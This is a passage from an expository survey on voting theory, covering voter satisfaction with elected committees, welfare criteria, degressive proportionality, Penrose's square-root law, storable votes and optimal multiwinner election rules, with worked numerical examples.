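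If some issues matter only to some voters, a referendum may no longer give the best total. Suppose an issue matters to 20 out of 100 voters, and 15 of those 20 want it accepted. If 50 of the other 80 vote no, the proposal fails by 55 votes to 45, and only five of the 20 people who care about the issue are satisfied. If those 20 had decided it alone, the proposal would have passed and 15 of them would have been satisfied.

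Even a vote among only those who care about an issue may not give the highest total if satisfaction is the share of a voter's important issues that are decided her way. Each decision is then worth half of the satisfaction of a voter with two important issues, but only a tenth for a voter with ten. On an issue they all care about, one voter with two important issues therefore outweighs two voters who each have ten. Nakada and colleagues discuss a general result that they call the Rae–Taylor–Fleurbaey theorem. Under this result, if voters' satisfaction counts with different weights, the weighted total is highest under a majority vote that gives each vote the same weight as that voter's satisfaction. The reason is the same as before, except that the decision goes to the side with the greater total weight.

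### Getting one's way and having influence

A voter can have a high satisfaction score without having any influence. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) distinguishes success, getting the result one voted for, from decisiveness, getting it when one's own vote was crucial. The political theorist Brian Barry wrote this relationship as success = decisiveness + luck. According to *power and luck* (2012), he understood power as a person's "ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction she wants.

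If each of three members votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no, a member gets her way with probability 0.75. Her vote is decisive with probability 0.5, and the remaining 0.25 is luck, because the other two members both vote her way. With 101 members, she gets her way with probability 0.54, of which only 0.08 comes from being decisive.

In Rae's model, a voter's success equals (1 + D)/2, where D is her decisiveness. *Success versus decisiveness* proves that this equation holds for every voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely. For example, if three members always vote alike and decide by majority, they always get their way, but none of them is ever decisive. Success and decisiveness are therefore different quantities, although researchers have sometimes concluded from the equation that they are the same thing on different scales.

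Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, argue that measuring success or decisiveness requires both the voting rule and a description of how people vote, so a satisfaction score never depends on the rule alone.

In *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, van den Brink and Steffen (2012) reserve the word "success" for outcomes that match a person's action and "satisfaction" for outcomes that match what she wants. In their example, someone who wants to be rich is lying on a beach when a seagull drops a diamond in his lap. He is satisfied, but he hasn't succeeded at anything. A voter whose committee makes the decisions she wants is in a similar position because she doesn't vote on the issues herself, although her ballot may have helped to elect the committee's members.

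We can tell satisfaction from influence by considering what would happen if the voter changed her mind. A voter might get her way 90% of the time because most people share her views. If she reversed all her preferences and nothing else changed, her satisfaction would drop to 10%, whereas a dictator who did the same would still get every decision she wanted.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that a voter's preference on one issue doesn't depend on the outcome of another. Suppose she wants a new hospital and the tax that would pay for it, but would rather have neither than a hospital without funding. If the committee approves the hospital and rejects the tax, one of the two decisions matches her wishes, so the score is 0.5. If it rejects both, the score is 0, although she prefers this outcome to the first. Scoring the two decisions as a single package would avoid the error.

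If members don't vote independently, the formula for majority rule can give a result that is too high or too low. Three members who each agree with a voter with probability 0.6 give her a satisfaction of 0.648 if they vote independently. If they belong to one party and always vote together, her satisfaction is 0.6. For a voter who agrees with each of them with probability 0.4, voting together raises satisfaction from 0.352 to 0.4.

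Members can also have a reason to coordinate. Rae noted that in a committee of five, three members can form a coalition, settle each issue by a majority among themselves and then vote as a bloc. This raises each coalition member's probability of getting her way from 0.6875 to 0.75. The other two members have no effect on the outcome, so their probability falls to 0.5. The average over all five drops from 0.6875 to 0.65.

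Members of such a coalition sometimes vote against their own preferences. If a committee decides a yes-or-no issue by majority and the issue is considered on its own, a member has no reason to do this, since voting for the option she likes less can only help it win. A deal that covers several issues can give her a reason.

Voters can also cast insincere ballots in the election. If the voter with agreement probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 exaggerates them to 1, 1 and 0 on her ballot, her calculated satisfaction under majority rule is 1, but her real satisfaction is still 0.666.

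Preferences may also change between the election and the decision. If a voter has changed her mind on a random 10% of issues by the time the committee votes, and the members vote as before, a satisfaction of 0.666 falls to about 0.633. Such random changes always move satisfaction towards 0.5. But if the members persuade her that they are right, her satisfaction rises even though their votes stay the same.

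A simple count gives all of a voter's important issues the same weight. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) points out that people rarely see issues as equally important, and cites a 2023 Pew Research study that found large partisan differences over which issues matter in the United States. If a voter cares five times as much about one issue as about each of two others, and gets the decision she wants only on those two, her score is 2/3 with a simple count but 2/7 with a weighted one.

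Rae set this problem aside by assuming that all preferences are equally strong. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, let the strength of preferences vary and found that majority rule can then be worse for everyone, judged before people know what they will want. In their example, three people decide by vote, and a hidden event affects all their preferences. In one case, most people mildly oppose a proposal and a few strongly favour it. In the other, most mildly favour it and a few strongly oppose it. Either way, someone outvoted two to one probably cares much more than the other two.

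Suppose a proposal is worth 3 to one person and −1 to each of the others, and rejecting it is worth 0 to everybody. The possible ways of deciding compare as follows.

| How they decide | Expected number of people satisfied | Expected total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 2 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Coin toss | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The minority gets its way | 1 | 1 |

The ranking by total benefit is the opposite of the ranking by satisfaction. Always siding with the minority would be best here, but it could give people a reason to misstate their preferences. Among rules that treat everyone alike and never reward a voter for lying, whatever the other voters do, the best one in this example follows a unanimous vote and tosses a coin otherwise.

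Majority rule fails in this way only when preferences are correlated and also differ in strength. If all preferences are equally strong, siding with the larger group gives the greatest total even when preferences are correlated. If preferences are independent, and strong feelings are equally likely on either side, people in the minority are no more likely to care strongly than people in the majority, so majority rule is again best. Schmitz and Tröger show that it is also best under a common kind of positive correlation, in which a person who strongly favours an option can expect others to favour it too. For example, majority rule is still best if a military threat makes everyone more inclined to support defence spending.

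## Adding up satisfaction across voters who disagree

Once every voter has a satisfaction score for each committee, we combine the scores to compare committees. When voters disagree, how we combine them can change which committee ranks highest.

Suppose 100 voters face 100 issues, and the same 60 voters disagree with the other 40 on every issue. If the majority always wins, mean satisfaction is 0.60. If each group wins in proportion to its size, the larger group gets its way on 60 issues and the smaller group on 40. Mean satisfaction is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

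### Four criteria

One criterion is the plain sum of all voters' satisfaction. Another is the satisfaction of the worst-off voter alone, an idea that economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls. Jaworski and Skowron use a third, the sum of log(1 + issues won) across voters, which they base on *Nash welfare*, a measure from the study of fair division. The most general option is to apply a *concave* function, such as the logarithm or square root, to each voter's satisfaction before adding, so that each further gain for a voter counts for less than the one before.

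For the 60–40 society, the four criteria give these values per voter:

| Issues won by the 60 and the 40 | Mean satisfaction | Worst-off voter | Mean log(1 + issues won) | Mean square root of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | **0.60** | 0 | 2.77 | 0.600 |
| 69 and 31 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 3.94 | **0.721** |
| 60 and 40 | 0.52 | 0.40 | **3.95** | 0.718 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.50 | **0.50** | 3.93 | 0.707 |

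Each criterion reaches its highest value, shown in bold, in a different row. Each issue handed to the smaller group satisfies 40 voters instead of 60, so it always lowers the plain sum. Under the logarithmic criterion, the first issue handed over adds about 27.7 to the smaller group's total and subtracts only 0.6 from the larger group's. With each further issue, the gain shrinks and the loss grows, until they are equal at a split of about 60 to 40.

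Jaworski and Skowron add 1 to the number of issues won because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The added 1 makes little difference over 100 issues but matters when there are few. With only one issue to decide, the logarithmic criterion also favours the majority.

Proportional outcomes therefore depend on using the logarithm, and a different curve gives a different split. One family of curves is p^(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ), where p is a voter's satisfaction and a higher ρ bends the curve more sharply. At ρ = 1, the logarithm replaces this formula. The best ratio between the two groups' wins is (60/40)^(1/ρ), which gives 69 to 31 for ρ = 1/2, 60 to 40 for ρ = 1 and 55 to 45 for ρ = 2. Setting ρ = 0 gives the plain sum, and the worst-off criterion is the limit as ρ grows.

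Brill, Laslier and Skowron found the same pattern for seats in *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (2016). They assumed that every voter approves of all the candidates of one party and nobody else. Top-K then gives the largest party every seat, and PAV's weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on give proportional shares. With weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, a party's seats are proportional to the square root of its votes, so two parties with 60% and 40% of the votes would get 55 and 45 of 100 seats.

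But a group with 60% of the seats can outvote the other group on every issue, so proportional seats don't guarantee a proportional share of the decisions. Even so, proportional rules such as STV always did best by the logarithmic measure in Jaworski and Skowron's simulations.

### How often the groups disagree

Koriyama and colleagues consider two countries that disagree on a fraction α of the issues. Under majority rule, citizens of the larger country are always satisfied, while citizens of the smaller one are satisfied only on the fraction 1 − α where the two agree. Would it be better to let the smaller country decide some of the disputed issues?

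Let n₁ and n₂ be the populations of the smaller and the larger country, and let ψ(p) be the utility a citizen gets from satisfaction p. Its slope, ψ′(p), is her *marginal utility*, the value of a little more satisfaction. Giving the smaller country some decisions raises the sum of utilities if

n₁/n₂ > ψ′(1)/ψ′(1 − α).

With a logarithmic ψ, the right-hand side is 1 − α. In a 60–40 society the left-hand side is 2/3, so the smaller group should win some disputed issues only if the groups disagree on more than a third of all issues. If they disagree on half, the smaller group should win a fifth of the disputed issues. Its satisfaction is then 0.6, compared with 0.9 for the larger group.

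The logarithmic criterion supports a proportional split of the disputed issues only when the groups disagree about everything. If a minority already gets much of what it wants because the groups agree, the criterion gives it less than a proportional share of the disputed issues. The result also depends on which issues are counted, since leaving out the uncontroversial ones would raise the minority's share.

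### One large country and many small ones

In the leading example from Koriyama and colleagues, a federal body has one large country with population n₁, more than half of the total, and C − 1 small ones with population n₂ each. Citizens within a country all agree, and each country is equally likely to want a yes or a no, independently of the others.

If voting weights are proportional to population, the large country decides everything. Its citizens are always satisfied, and everyone else is satisfied half the time, by luck. The sum of utilities is

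U = n₁ψ(1) + (C − 1)n₂ψ(1/2).

Now reduce the large country's weight just enough that it loses when all the small countries vote against it. This happens with probability ε = 1/2^(C − 1). Satisfaction falls by ε in the large country and rises by ε in the small ones:

U′ = n₁ψ(1 − ε) + (C − 1)n₂ψ(1/2 + ε).

When ε is small, U′ is greater than U if

ψ′(1)/ψ′(1/2) < (C − 1)n₂/n₁.

The right-hand side is the small countries' total population divided by the large country's, so it is below 1. If ψ is linear, the left-hand side is 1, so the change never helps. If ψ is logarithmic, the left-hand side is 1/2, and the change helps if the small countries together have more than half as many people as the large one.

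With 60 million people in the large country and 10 million in each of four small ones, the possibilities are as follows.

| Weights | Satisfaction, large country | Satisfaction, small countries | Mean satisfaction | Mean log of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | **0.800** | −0.277 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.9375 | 0.5625 | 0.788 | **−0.269** |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 | 0.688 | −0.375 |

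Proportional weights maximize the plain sum, and equal weights are best for the worst-off citizen. Weights in between maximize the sum of logarithms, and the large country still wins 15 times out of 16 under them. Population shares are again 60 to 40, but the smaller side is now divided and often agrees with the large country by chance, so maximizing the sum of logarithms requires a much smaller concession.

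### Why small countries get more weight per head

The general model allows citizens of the same country to disagree. Each country receives a signal, yes or no with equal probability, which represents its general opinion. Each citizen follows her country's signal with probability μ, which is above 1/2 and the same in every country. If the decision matches a country's signal with probability s, the satisfaction of a citizen of that country is μs + (1 − μ)(1 − s). If μ = 0.8 and the decision always matches the country's signal, its citizens are satisfied 80% of the time.

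A country may have one delegate with a weighted vote, as in a council, or several representatives who split as its citizens do, as in a parliament. Both arrangements lead to the same decisions when a proposal needs more than half of the total weight to pass. Internal opposition cancels the same fraction of every country's votes, so the balance between countries does not change.

Koriyama and colleagues then look for the best decision rule of any kind, including rules that use chance. The proof runs roughly as follows:

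1. Take any set of countries that might favour a proposal. Making the proposal slightly more likely to pass in that case benefits these countries and hurts the others.
2. The benefit to a country is proportional to its population n times the marginal utility of its citizens, ψ′(π), where π is their satisfaction under the best rule.
3. The proposal should therefore pass if the countries in favour have the larger total of n × ψ′(π). This is a weighted majority vote in which each country's weight is n × ψ′(π).
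4. Under the best rule, citizens of a larger country are satisfied at least as often as those of a smaller one. Otherwise, swapping the two countries' roles would raise the sum.
5. Because ψ is concave, people who are satisfied more often have lower marginal utility. Larger countries therefore get less weight per head, though never less weight in total.

This pattern is called *degressive proportionality*. If ψ is linear, marginal utility is the same for everyone, so weights are proportional to population. If only the worst-off citizen counts, all countries have equal weight.

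Finding the weights takes trial and error because they depend on satisfaction, which in turn depends on them. In the five-country example with a logarithmic ψ, marginal utility is 1/π. Proportional weights give satisfaction of 1 for the large country and 0.5 for each small one, which implies new weights of 60/1 = 60 and 10/0.5 = 20, a ratio of three to one. With those weights, satisfaction is 0.9375 and 0.5625, and the ratio becomes 3.6 to one. The large country still loses only when all four others oppose it, so satisfaction doesn't change and the search ends. The large country therefore gets 3.6 times the weight of a small country with one-sixth of its population.

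An earlier version of the paper applies this method to the 751 seats of the European Parliament, for the 27 member states at the time. It assumes that all citizens of a country agree with each other. The table also shows seat numbers strictly proportional to population for comparison.

| Country | Population (millions) | Proportional seats | Logarithmic ψ | ρ = 2 | Lisbon Treaty seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
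| Germany | 82.4 | 125.6 | 108.8 | 97.3 | 96 |
| Poland | 38.2 | 58.1 | 59.2 | 58.6 | 51 |
| Greece | 11.1 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 21.8 | 22 |
| Malta | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 6 |

The sharper curve comes close to the real figures for Germany and Greece, but both curves give Malta far fewer than its six seats. Maltese citizens would be satisfied about 50% of the time with or without an extra seat, so their marginal utility from one is hardly higher than that of the Greeks. Diminishing returns can justify a smaller delegation for Germany, but the guaranteed minimum for tiny states needs another argument.

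The theorem also requires countries to form their opinions independently. If several small countries always agree, they act as one large country, and weight per head may no longer fall with population.

### A fact about people or a value judgement

Koriyama and colleagues offer two interpretations of the curve. It may describe how people benefit from decisions. Suppose that each of K independent decisions is worth one dollar to a voter if it goes her way, and that u(k) is her utility from k dollars. Her expected utility is

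ψ(p) = Σ C(K, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(K − k) · u(k), with k running from 0 to K.

If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, ψ is concave. For example, with two decisions and utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5 for zero, one and two wins, ψ(p) = 2p − p²/2. Going from never winning to winning half the time adds 0.875 to ψ, and going from there to always winning adds 0.625.

On this view, we can test whether a voter's utility is concave. We could ask her to choose between a committee that will side with her on exactly 50 of 100 issues and a coin toss between one that always sides with her and one that never does. If she prefers the certain 50, her utility is concave. But some decisions have increasing returns. Koriyama and colleagues mention military sanctions that work only if the committee votes for them repeatedly, so that winning once is worth little. They suggest treating such linked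 decisions as one theme and assuming diminishing returns across themes.

Even if every voter gave a clear answer, we still would not know how one person's loss compares with another's gain. The model assumes that everybody has the same ψ. It also covers only political decisions. A minority that loses every vote might be prosperous in other ways, and diminishing returns would then count against helping it.

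Alternatively, the curve may express the values of whoever designs the institution. A designer who dislikes inequality will give more weight to a gain for a dissatisfied voter than to the same gain for a satisfied one, even if both would enjoy it equally. The formula is the same, but her weighting is a value judgment that can't be tested with a survey. A member of the majority who thinks every voter's satisfaction should count equally can reject her curve without making a factual mistake.

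The value judgement seems the more secure basis for helping the 40 in the opening example, because the case for giving them some decisions does not seem to depend on measuring how quickly the satisfaction from each extra win declines. But relying on that judgement makes the choice between 0.60 and 0.52 partly a moral one, and using the plain sum is a moral choice too.

### Stakes and expected support

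Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, also maximise the sum of utilities, but with linear utility. Each country has one representative, and the best weight for her vote is the expected number of people in her country who agree with it minus the number who disagree. If 62% of a country of ten million typically agree with her vote and 38% disagree, this surplus is 24% of the population, or 2.4 million people.

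Stronger preferences also raise a country's weight. In the 60–40 society, the smaller group should get its way on an issue if its members care more than 1.5 times as much about it as members of the larger group do. This argument doesn't assume diminishing returns, because the stakes come from the issues themselves. In Koriyama and colleagues' model, the stakes depend on how often a country wins on other issues.

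A country's expected surplus can differ from its population. In a small example, two countries have one citizen each and a third has three, and all five people choose independently between two equally likely options. In the third country, the vote is unanimous with probability 1/4, for a surplus of 3, and otherwise splits two to one, for a surplus of 1. Its expected surplus is therefore 1.5, so the best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5. With these weights, any two countries can outvote the other. Mean satisfaction is 0.675, compared with 0.65 if the third country has a weight of 3 and so decides every vote.

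Barberà and Jackson do not aim for equal treatment. If all countries are equally cohesive, the weights they consider best are proportional to population, and citizens of large countries get their way more often than citizens of small ones. They also compare two sets of voting weights for the EU's Council of Ministers. The weights in the Nice Treaty of 2000 fit a model in which countries consist of independent blocs of a million like-minded people. The proportional weights proposed in 2003 fit a model in which every country has the same number of blocs, with larger blocs in larger countries.

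### Penrose's square-root law

If every citizen forms her opinion independently, the surplus grows with the square root of the population. Among a million people who each toss a fair coin, the winning side is ahead by about 800 votes on average. Among 100 million, it is ahead by about 8,000. A country with 100 times the population should therefore have only ten times the weight.

In 1946, Lionel Penrose proposed square-root voting weights for the United Nations General Assembly to give citizens of all countries equal voting power. According to *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, he hoped the Assembly would become part of a kind of world government. The chance that one vote decides a national ballot is inversely proportional to the square root of the country's population, so weighting each country's vote by that square root offsets the difference.

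Penrose's law also gives small countries more weight per head, but for a different reason from Koriyama and colleagues' theorem. It would hold even if utility were linear, but it requires citizens' opinions to be independent. If each citizen follows a national signal with probability 0.51, a country of a million has an expected surplus of about 20,000, far more than the 800 due to chance. The surplus is then close to 2% of the population in every large country, so weights should be roughly proportional to population. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* reaches the same general formula as Barberà and Jackson by looking for the weights that bring a council closest to the popular vote.

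Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, used election results to test the assumption that voters are independent. Under that assumption, the winner's percentage margin would shrink in proportion to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of voters. For US presidential votes by state from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent was −0.16. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, so its typical margin would be about 16% of Vermont's if voters were independent, but is about 56% under the fitted curve. Other American and European elections also had exponents closer to 0 than to −0.5.

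Gelman and colleagues then removed the national swings from the data and shuffled congressional districts at random among the states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what the law predicts. Shared state, regional and national swings therefore explain why the law fails for real elections. They conclude that proportional weights are basically fair.

Defenders of the law reply that a constitution has to last, and nobody knows which opinions will be correlated. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) acknowledges that real voters are not independent but calls independence a reasonable assumption for designing a future system. The reply is weak because independence is itself a strong prediction. It implies that a national vote among 80 million people would typically be decided by about 7,000 votes, which a designer can be confident is wrong without knowing anything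 about future issues.

Proportional weights also depend on the assumption that opinions are correlated within countries but not between them. *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters* (2021) studies voters who influence one another weakly and equally across the whole union. The best weight is then the same constant for every country plus a term proportional to the square root of its population. This favours small countries even more than Penrose's square-root weights do.

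### Storable votes

All these weights are fixed in advance, but a minority may care intensely about one issue and hardly at all about the next. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed *storable votes* in 2005 to deal with this. A voter can save her vote from one issue and cast it on a later one, and the side with more votes wins.

Suppose the 60 and the 40 face two issues, and everyone has two votes in total. The 60 care equally about both issues and cast one vote on each. The 40 care five times as much about the second issue as about the first, so they save both votes for the second. They lose the first issue by 60 to 0 and win the second by 80 to 60.

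Simple satisfaction falls from 0.60 to 0.50, because one of the two decisions now satisfies only 40 people. But if every member of the larger group values each issue at 1, and every member of the smaller group values one issue at 1 and the other at 5, the total benefit rises from 120 to 260. Storable votes therefore score better on a plain sum only if the sum accounts for how much people care about each issue.

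They also discourage exaggeration, because a vote used on one issue is not available for the next. Any rule that simply asks people how strongly they feel lacks this limit, so voters can claim to care strongly about everything.

But the minority isn't guaranteed to succeed. If the 60 expect the 40 to save their votes, the 60 can save theirs too and win the second issue by 120 to 80. A single vote from the minority would then win the first issue. Each side has to guess where the other will concentrate its votes, and a minority that guesses badly may win nothing.

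Jaworski and Skowron point out that the research on storable votes deals with people who decide issues directly. On an elected committee, the members would hold the votes, and a member might save hers for an issue that matters more to her than to the people who elected her.

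## Matching the election rule to the way the committee decides

Skowron scores a committee by adding up the voters' satisfaction. Which committee has the highest total depends on the decision rule, which turns the members' votes into decisions. An election rule is *optimal* for a decision rule if it elects a committee with the highest total for every possible set of ballots.

### Best committees for one set of ballots

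In Skowron's opening example, six voters elect three of eight candidates. Each voter cares about one issue and approves of the candidates who share her view on it. The last column shows how many committee members share her view if c1, c2 and c3 are elected.

| Voter | Approves of | Allies on the committee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c1, c2, c5, c8 | 2 |
| 2 | c1, c2, c3, c4, c5, c6 | 3 |
| 3 | c1, c3, c4, c7 | 2 |
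| 4 | c2, c3, c7 | 2 |
| 5 | c1, c4, c5, c6 | 1 |
| 6 | c2, c3, c6, c8 | 2 |

If this committee decides by majority, a voter needs at least two allies on it to get her way. Five of the six voters have at least two, and no other committee would satisfy as many. Under random dictatorship, a voter's satisfaction is a third of her number of allies. These numbers add up to 12 across the six voters, so the committee satisfies four voters in expectation, which is again the most any committee can achieve.

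Under unanimity, the number of voters a committee satisfies depends on whether they want proposals passed or rejected. If they all want proposals rejected, a voter needs only one ally on the committee to block a proposal, so the committee of c1, c2 and c3 satisfies all six voters. If they all want proposals passed, a voter needs all three members as allies, and that committee satisfies only voter 2. The committee of c1, c2 and c5 would then be better, because it satisfies voters 1 and 2.

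Majority rule beats random dictatorship on these ballots but not on all ballots. Suppose each of six voters has exactly one ally on a committee of three. Majority rule satisfies none of them, while random dictatorship satisfies two on average. For any committee of three, switching from random dictatorship to majority rule raises the satisfaction of each voter with two allies by 1/3 and lowers that of each voter with one ally by 1/3. Majority rule is therefore better exactly when more voters have two allies than have one.

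Skowron gives a second set of ballots for six voters and eight candidates, with far fewer approvals. No committee can satisfy more than two voters when it decides by majority, but one committee satisfies 2⅔ voters in expectation when it decides by random dictatorship.

### Voters with one known issue

Skowron's first theorem covers voters like these, who each have one important issue and know where every candidate stands on it. If K is odd, the median rule is optimal for majority decisions and top-K is optimal for random dictatorship.

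The proof compares a voter's satisfaction with the score her ballot gives the committee. Under majority rule, her satisfaction is 1 if she approves of at least (K + 1)/2 members and 0 otherwise. The median rule counts only the median of her scores for the members, which is 1 in the same cases. Under random dictatorship, her satisfaction is the number of members she approves of, divided by K. Summed over all voters, this is the committee's total approvals divided by K, and top-K elects the committee with the most approvals.

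Choosing the wrong election rule can make the committee's decisions match voters' preferences less often. Suppose 60 voters each approve of two of the candidates a, b and c, with 20 voters for each pair, and another 50 voters each approve of d, e and f. If the committee decides by majority, the possible results are as follows.

| Election rule | Committee | Voters satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Median rule | a, b, c | 60 |
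| Top-K | d, e, f | 50 |
| PAV or Chamberlin–Courant | For example a, b, d | 20 |

PAV and Chamberlin–Courant give both groups seats, but then only the 20 voters who approve of both a and b have two allies. The other 90 have one ally each and lose.

The example also shows that adding seats can change the best committee completely. The best choice for a single seat is d, e or f, each approved by 50 voters, but none of them wins when there are three seats. Faliszewski, Slinko and colleagues (2018), in *Committee Scoring Rules*, study rules that score committees by their members' positions in voters' rankings. They prove that among these rules, only those that score each candidate separately, with the same scores for every committee size, guarantee that all winners keep their places when a seat is added. A body that decides by majority and expects to expand may have to give up this guarantee.

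### Why unanimity has no optimal rule

Under unanimity, voters who want a proposal rejected need only one ally on the committee. Chamberlin–Courant with approval ballots counts the voters who approve of at least one member, so it is optimal if all voters want rejection. If all voters want acceptance, the optimal rule is *K-median*, which scores a committee only by each voter's least favourite member and so counts the voters who approve of the whole committee.

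Neither is optimal in general. Skowron's counterexample has two seats and two voters. Voter 1 approves of c1 and c2, and voter 2 approves only of c3. If both want their proposals rejected, c1 and c3 satisfy both voters, whereas c1 and c2 satisfy only voter 1. If both want their proposals passed, c1 and c2 still satisfy voter 1, but c1 and c3 satisfy neither voter. The ballots are the same in both cases, so no election rule that uses only the ballots can always choose the better committee.

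One remedy would be to ask voters which way they want their issues decided. Another is to estimate the probability λ that a voter wants rejection. If λ is the same for every voter, whatever her ballot, her favourite member should get weight λ, her least favourite 1 − λ, and the others zero. In the two-voter example, c1 and c3 then satisfy 2λ voters in expectation and c1 and c2 satisfy one, so the first pair is better if λ is above 1/2. Skowron and colleagues studied these weights for other purposes, and their results imply that a Chamberlin–Courant committee always achieves at least a fraction λ of the best possible total.

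Skowron recommends Chamberlin–Courant with unanimity where the status quo should change only in indisputable cases, as when a jury votes on a conviction. A body that can veto constitutional amendments would be a better example, because a jury's question has a correct answer and the satisfaction standard measures only whether decisions match voters' preferences. He recommends the K-median rule where rejecting a good proposal does more harm than passing a bad one. But such a committee would do better to drop the unanimity requirement. If one yes vote were enough to pass a proposal, each voter who wanted it to pass would need only one committee member who agreed, and Chamberlin–Courant would be optimal for those voters.

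Earlier work also linked election rules to decision rules. According to *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Tree* (2020), Chamberlin and Courant assumed that each member's vote would be weighted in proportion to the number of voters she represents, or that the committee would mainly deliberate. Monroe assumed equal votes, so his rule makes each member represent an equal share of the electorate.

### Members who don't always vote as expected

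If voters can't be certain how candidates will vote, Skowron's two agreement probabilities for approval ballots apply: p for candidates a voter approves of, and q = 1 − p for all others. These two values are the same for all voters, and members vote independently. His second theorem is that every decision rule that treats yes and no votes alike then has an optimal election rule in the family that weights a voter's first, second and later approved members. The proof shows how to find the weights:

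1. A voter's satisfaction depends only on how many members she approves of. Let s(j) be her satisfaction if she approves of j of them.
2. Set the weight on the j-th approved member to s(j) − s(j − 1), the satisfaction that this member adds.
3. A voter who approves of j members then gives the committee a score of s(j) − s(0), because the intermediate terms cancel.
4. With n voters, the committee's score is its total satisfaction minus n × s(0). The amount subtracted is the same for every committee, so the highest score goes to the committee with the highest total satisfaction.

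The table applies this to a committee of three that decides by majority.

| Agreement with approved and other candidates | s(0), s(1), s(2), s(3) | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.028, 0.172, 0.828, 0.972 | 0.144, 0.656, 0.144 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.104, 0.296, 0.704, 0.896 | 0.192, 0.408, 0.192 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.42525, 0.47475, 0.52525, 0.57475 | 0.0495, 0.0505, 0.0495 |

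The first row is the median rule. In the last row the weights are almost equal, so the best rule is close to top-K. Noisy representation therefore moves the best rule from the median rule towards top-K, even though the committee still decides by majority.

Replacing a member the voter doesn't approve of with one she does changes the result only if the other two members split. The weight of the added approved member is therefore p − q times the probability of that split. If members are predictable, a split is likely only when the voter approves of exactly one of the other two, so the second approved member has the most weight. If members are unpredictable, the other two split about half the time whether or not she approves of them, so every approved member has about the same weight.

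Skowron's printed formula leaves out the subtraction of s(0), which makes the first weight too large. The omission makes no difference if members are fully predictable, because s(0) is then zero. But with agreement probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the first weight would be 0.475 instead of 0.0495, and the rule would behave much like Chamberlin–Courant. In the earlier election in which 66 voters approve of a, b and c, 33 of d and one of e, the uncorrected rule would elect a, b and d, although a, b and c give higher total satisfaction (52.4 against 50.8). The theorem still holds with the corrected weights.

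In the example with 60 and 50 voters, the best committee changes as members become less predictable:

| Agreement with approved and other candidates | Total satisfaction, a, b, c | Total satisfaction, d, e, f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | **60** | 50 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | **51.1** | 50.3 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 47.4 | **51.0** |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 52.8 | **54.3** |

The two committees are equally good when p is about 0.887. A voter with two allies loses if either ally votes against her and the third member does too, as expected. With three allies, she still wins if one of them votes against her.

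Under random dictatorship, each additional approved member raises s(j) by the same amount, (p − q)/K. The weights are therefore all equal, and top-K is optimal at every noise level.

### Where this leaves proportional rules

Under both majority rule and random dictatorship, the weights are the same read forwards or backwards. This holds for every decision rule that treats yes and no votes alike, because swapping a voter's approvals and disapprovals gives s(K − j) = 1 − s(j). PAV and Chamberlin–Courant both put more weight on a voter's first approved member than on her last, so neither can be optimal for such a decision rule in this model.

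In the election with 66, 33 and one voters, choosing c or d for the third seat makes no difference when members are perfectly predictable. But with agreement probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, giving the seat to c yields a total of 62.7, while giving it to d yields only 56.3. A voter gains as much from a first ally on the committee as from a third, so the seat should go to the larger group's candidate, c, rather than the minority's.

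However, this depends on the assumption that q = 1 − p, that is, that voters disagree with candidates they don't approve of as often as they agree with those they do. Voters may leave a candidate unmarked because they know little about her. Suppose voters agree with approved candidates 90% of the time and with all others half the time. The proof still works, but the weights become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.072. With two seats, the larger group's voters already get the decisions they want 90% of the time, so a third seat adds little. Electing d gives her supporters their first approved member, which raises their satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.7. The total is now 83.0 with d and 81.2 with c.

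If p is 0.9, voters need only agree with unmarked candidates about 24% of the time. A small change in what a blank on the ballot means can therefore decide whether the proportional committee is best.

### When agreement comes in degrees

Approval ballots allow only two levels of agreement. If every voter can have a different agreement probability with every candidate, no set of weights is enough in general. For a committee of three that decides by majority, a voter with agreement probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ has a satisfaction of

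p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

A weighted sum of the three probabilities can't reproduce their products. For example, a voter who agrees with two members half the time and never with the third gets her way only when both of the first two agree with her. Her satisfaction is therefore 0.25, but the median rule would give her a score of 0.5.

Skowron uses the satisfaction formula as the election rule. The rule computes every voter's satisfaction with every possible committee and elects the committee with the highest total. When the committee decides by random dictatorship, this is unnecessary because a voter's satisfaction is the average of the agreement probabilities, so Top-K remains optimal.

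With graded agreement, the best committee may have no variety. In another of Skowron's examples, voters are split equally into left-wing, centrist and right-wing groups, and each group cares about one issue of its own. A voter always agrees with a candidate from the same group, agrees half the time if exactly one of them is a centrist, and never agrees if they are from opposite wings.

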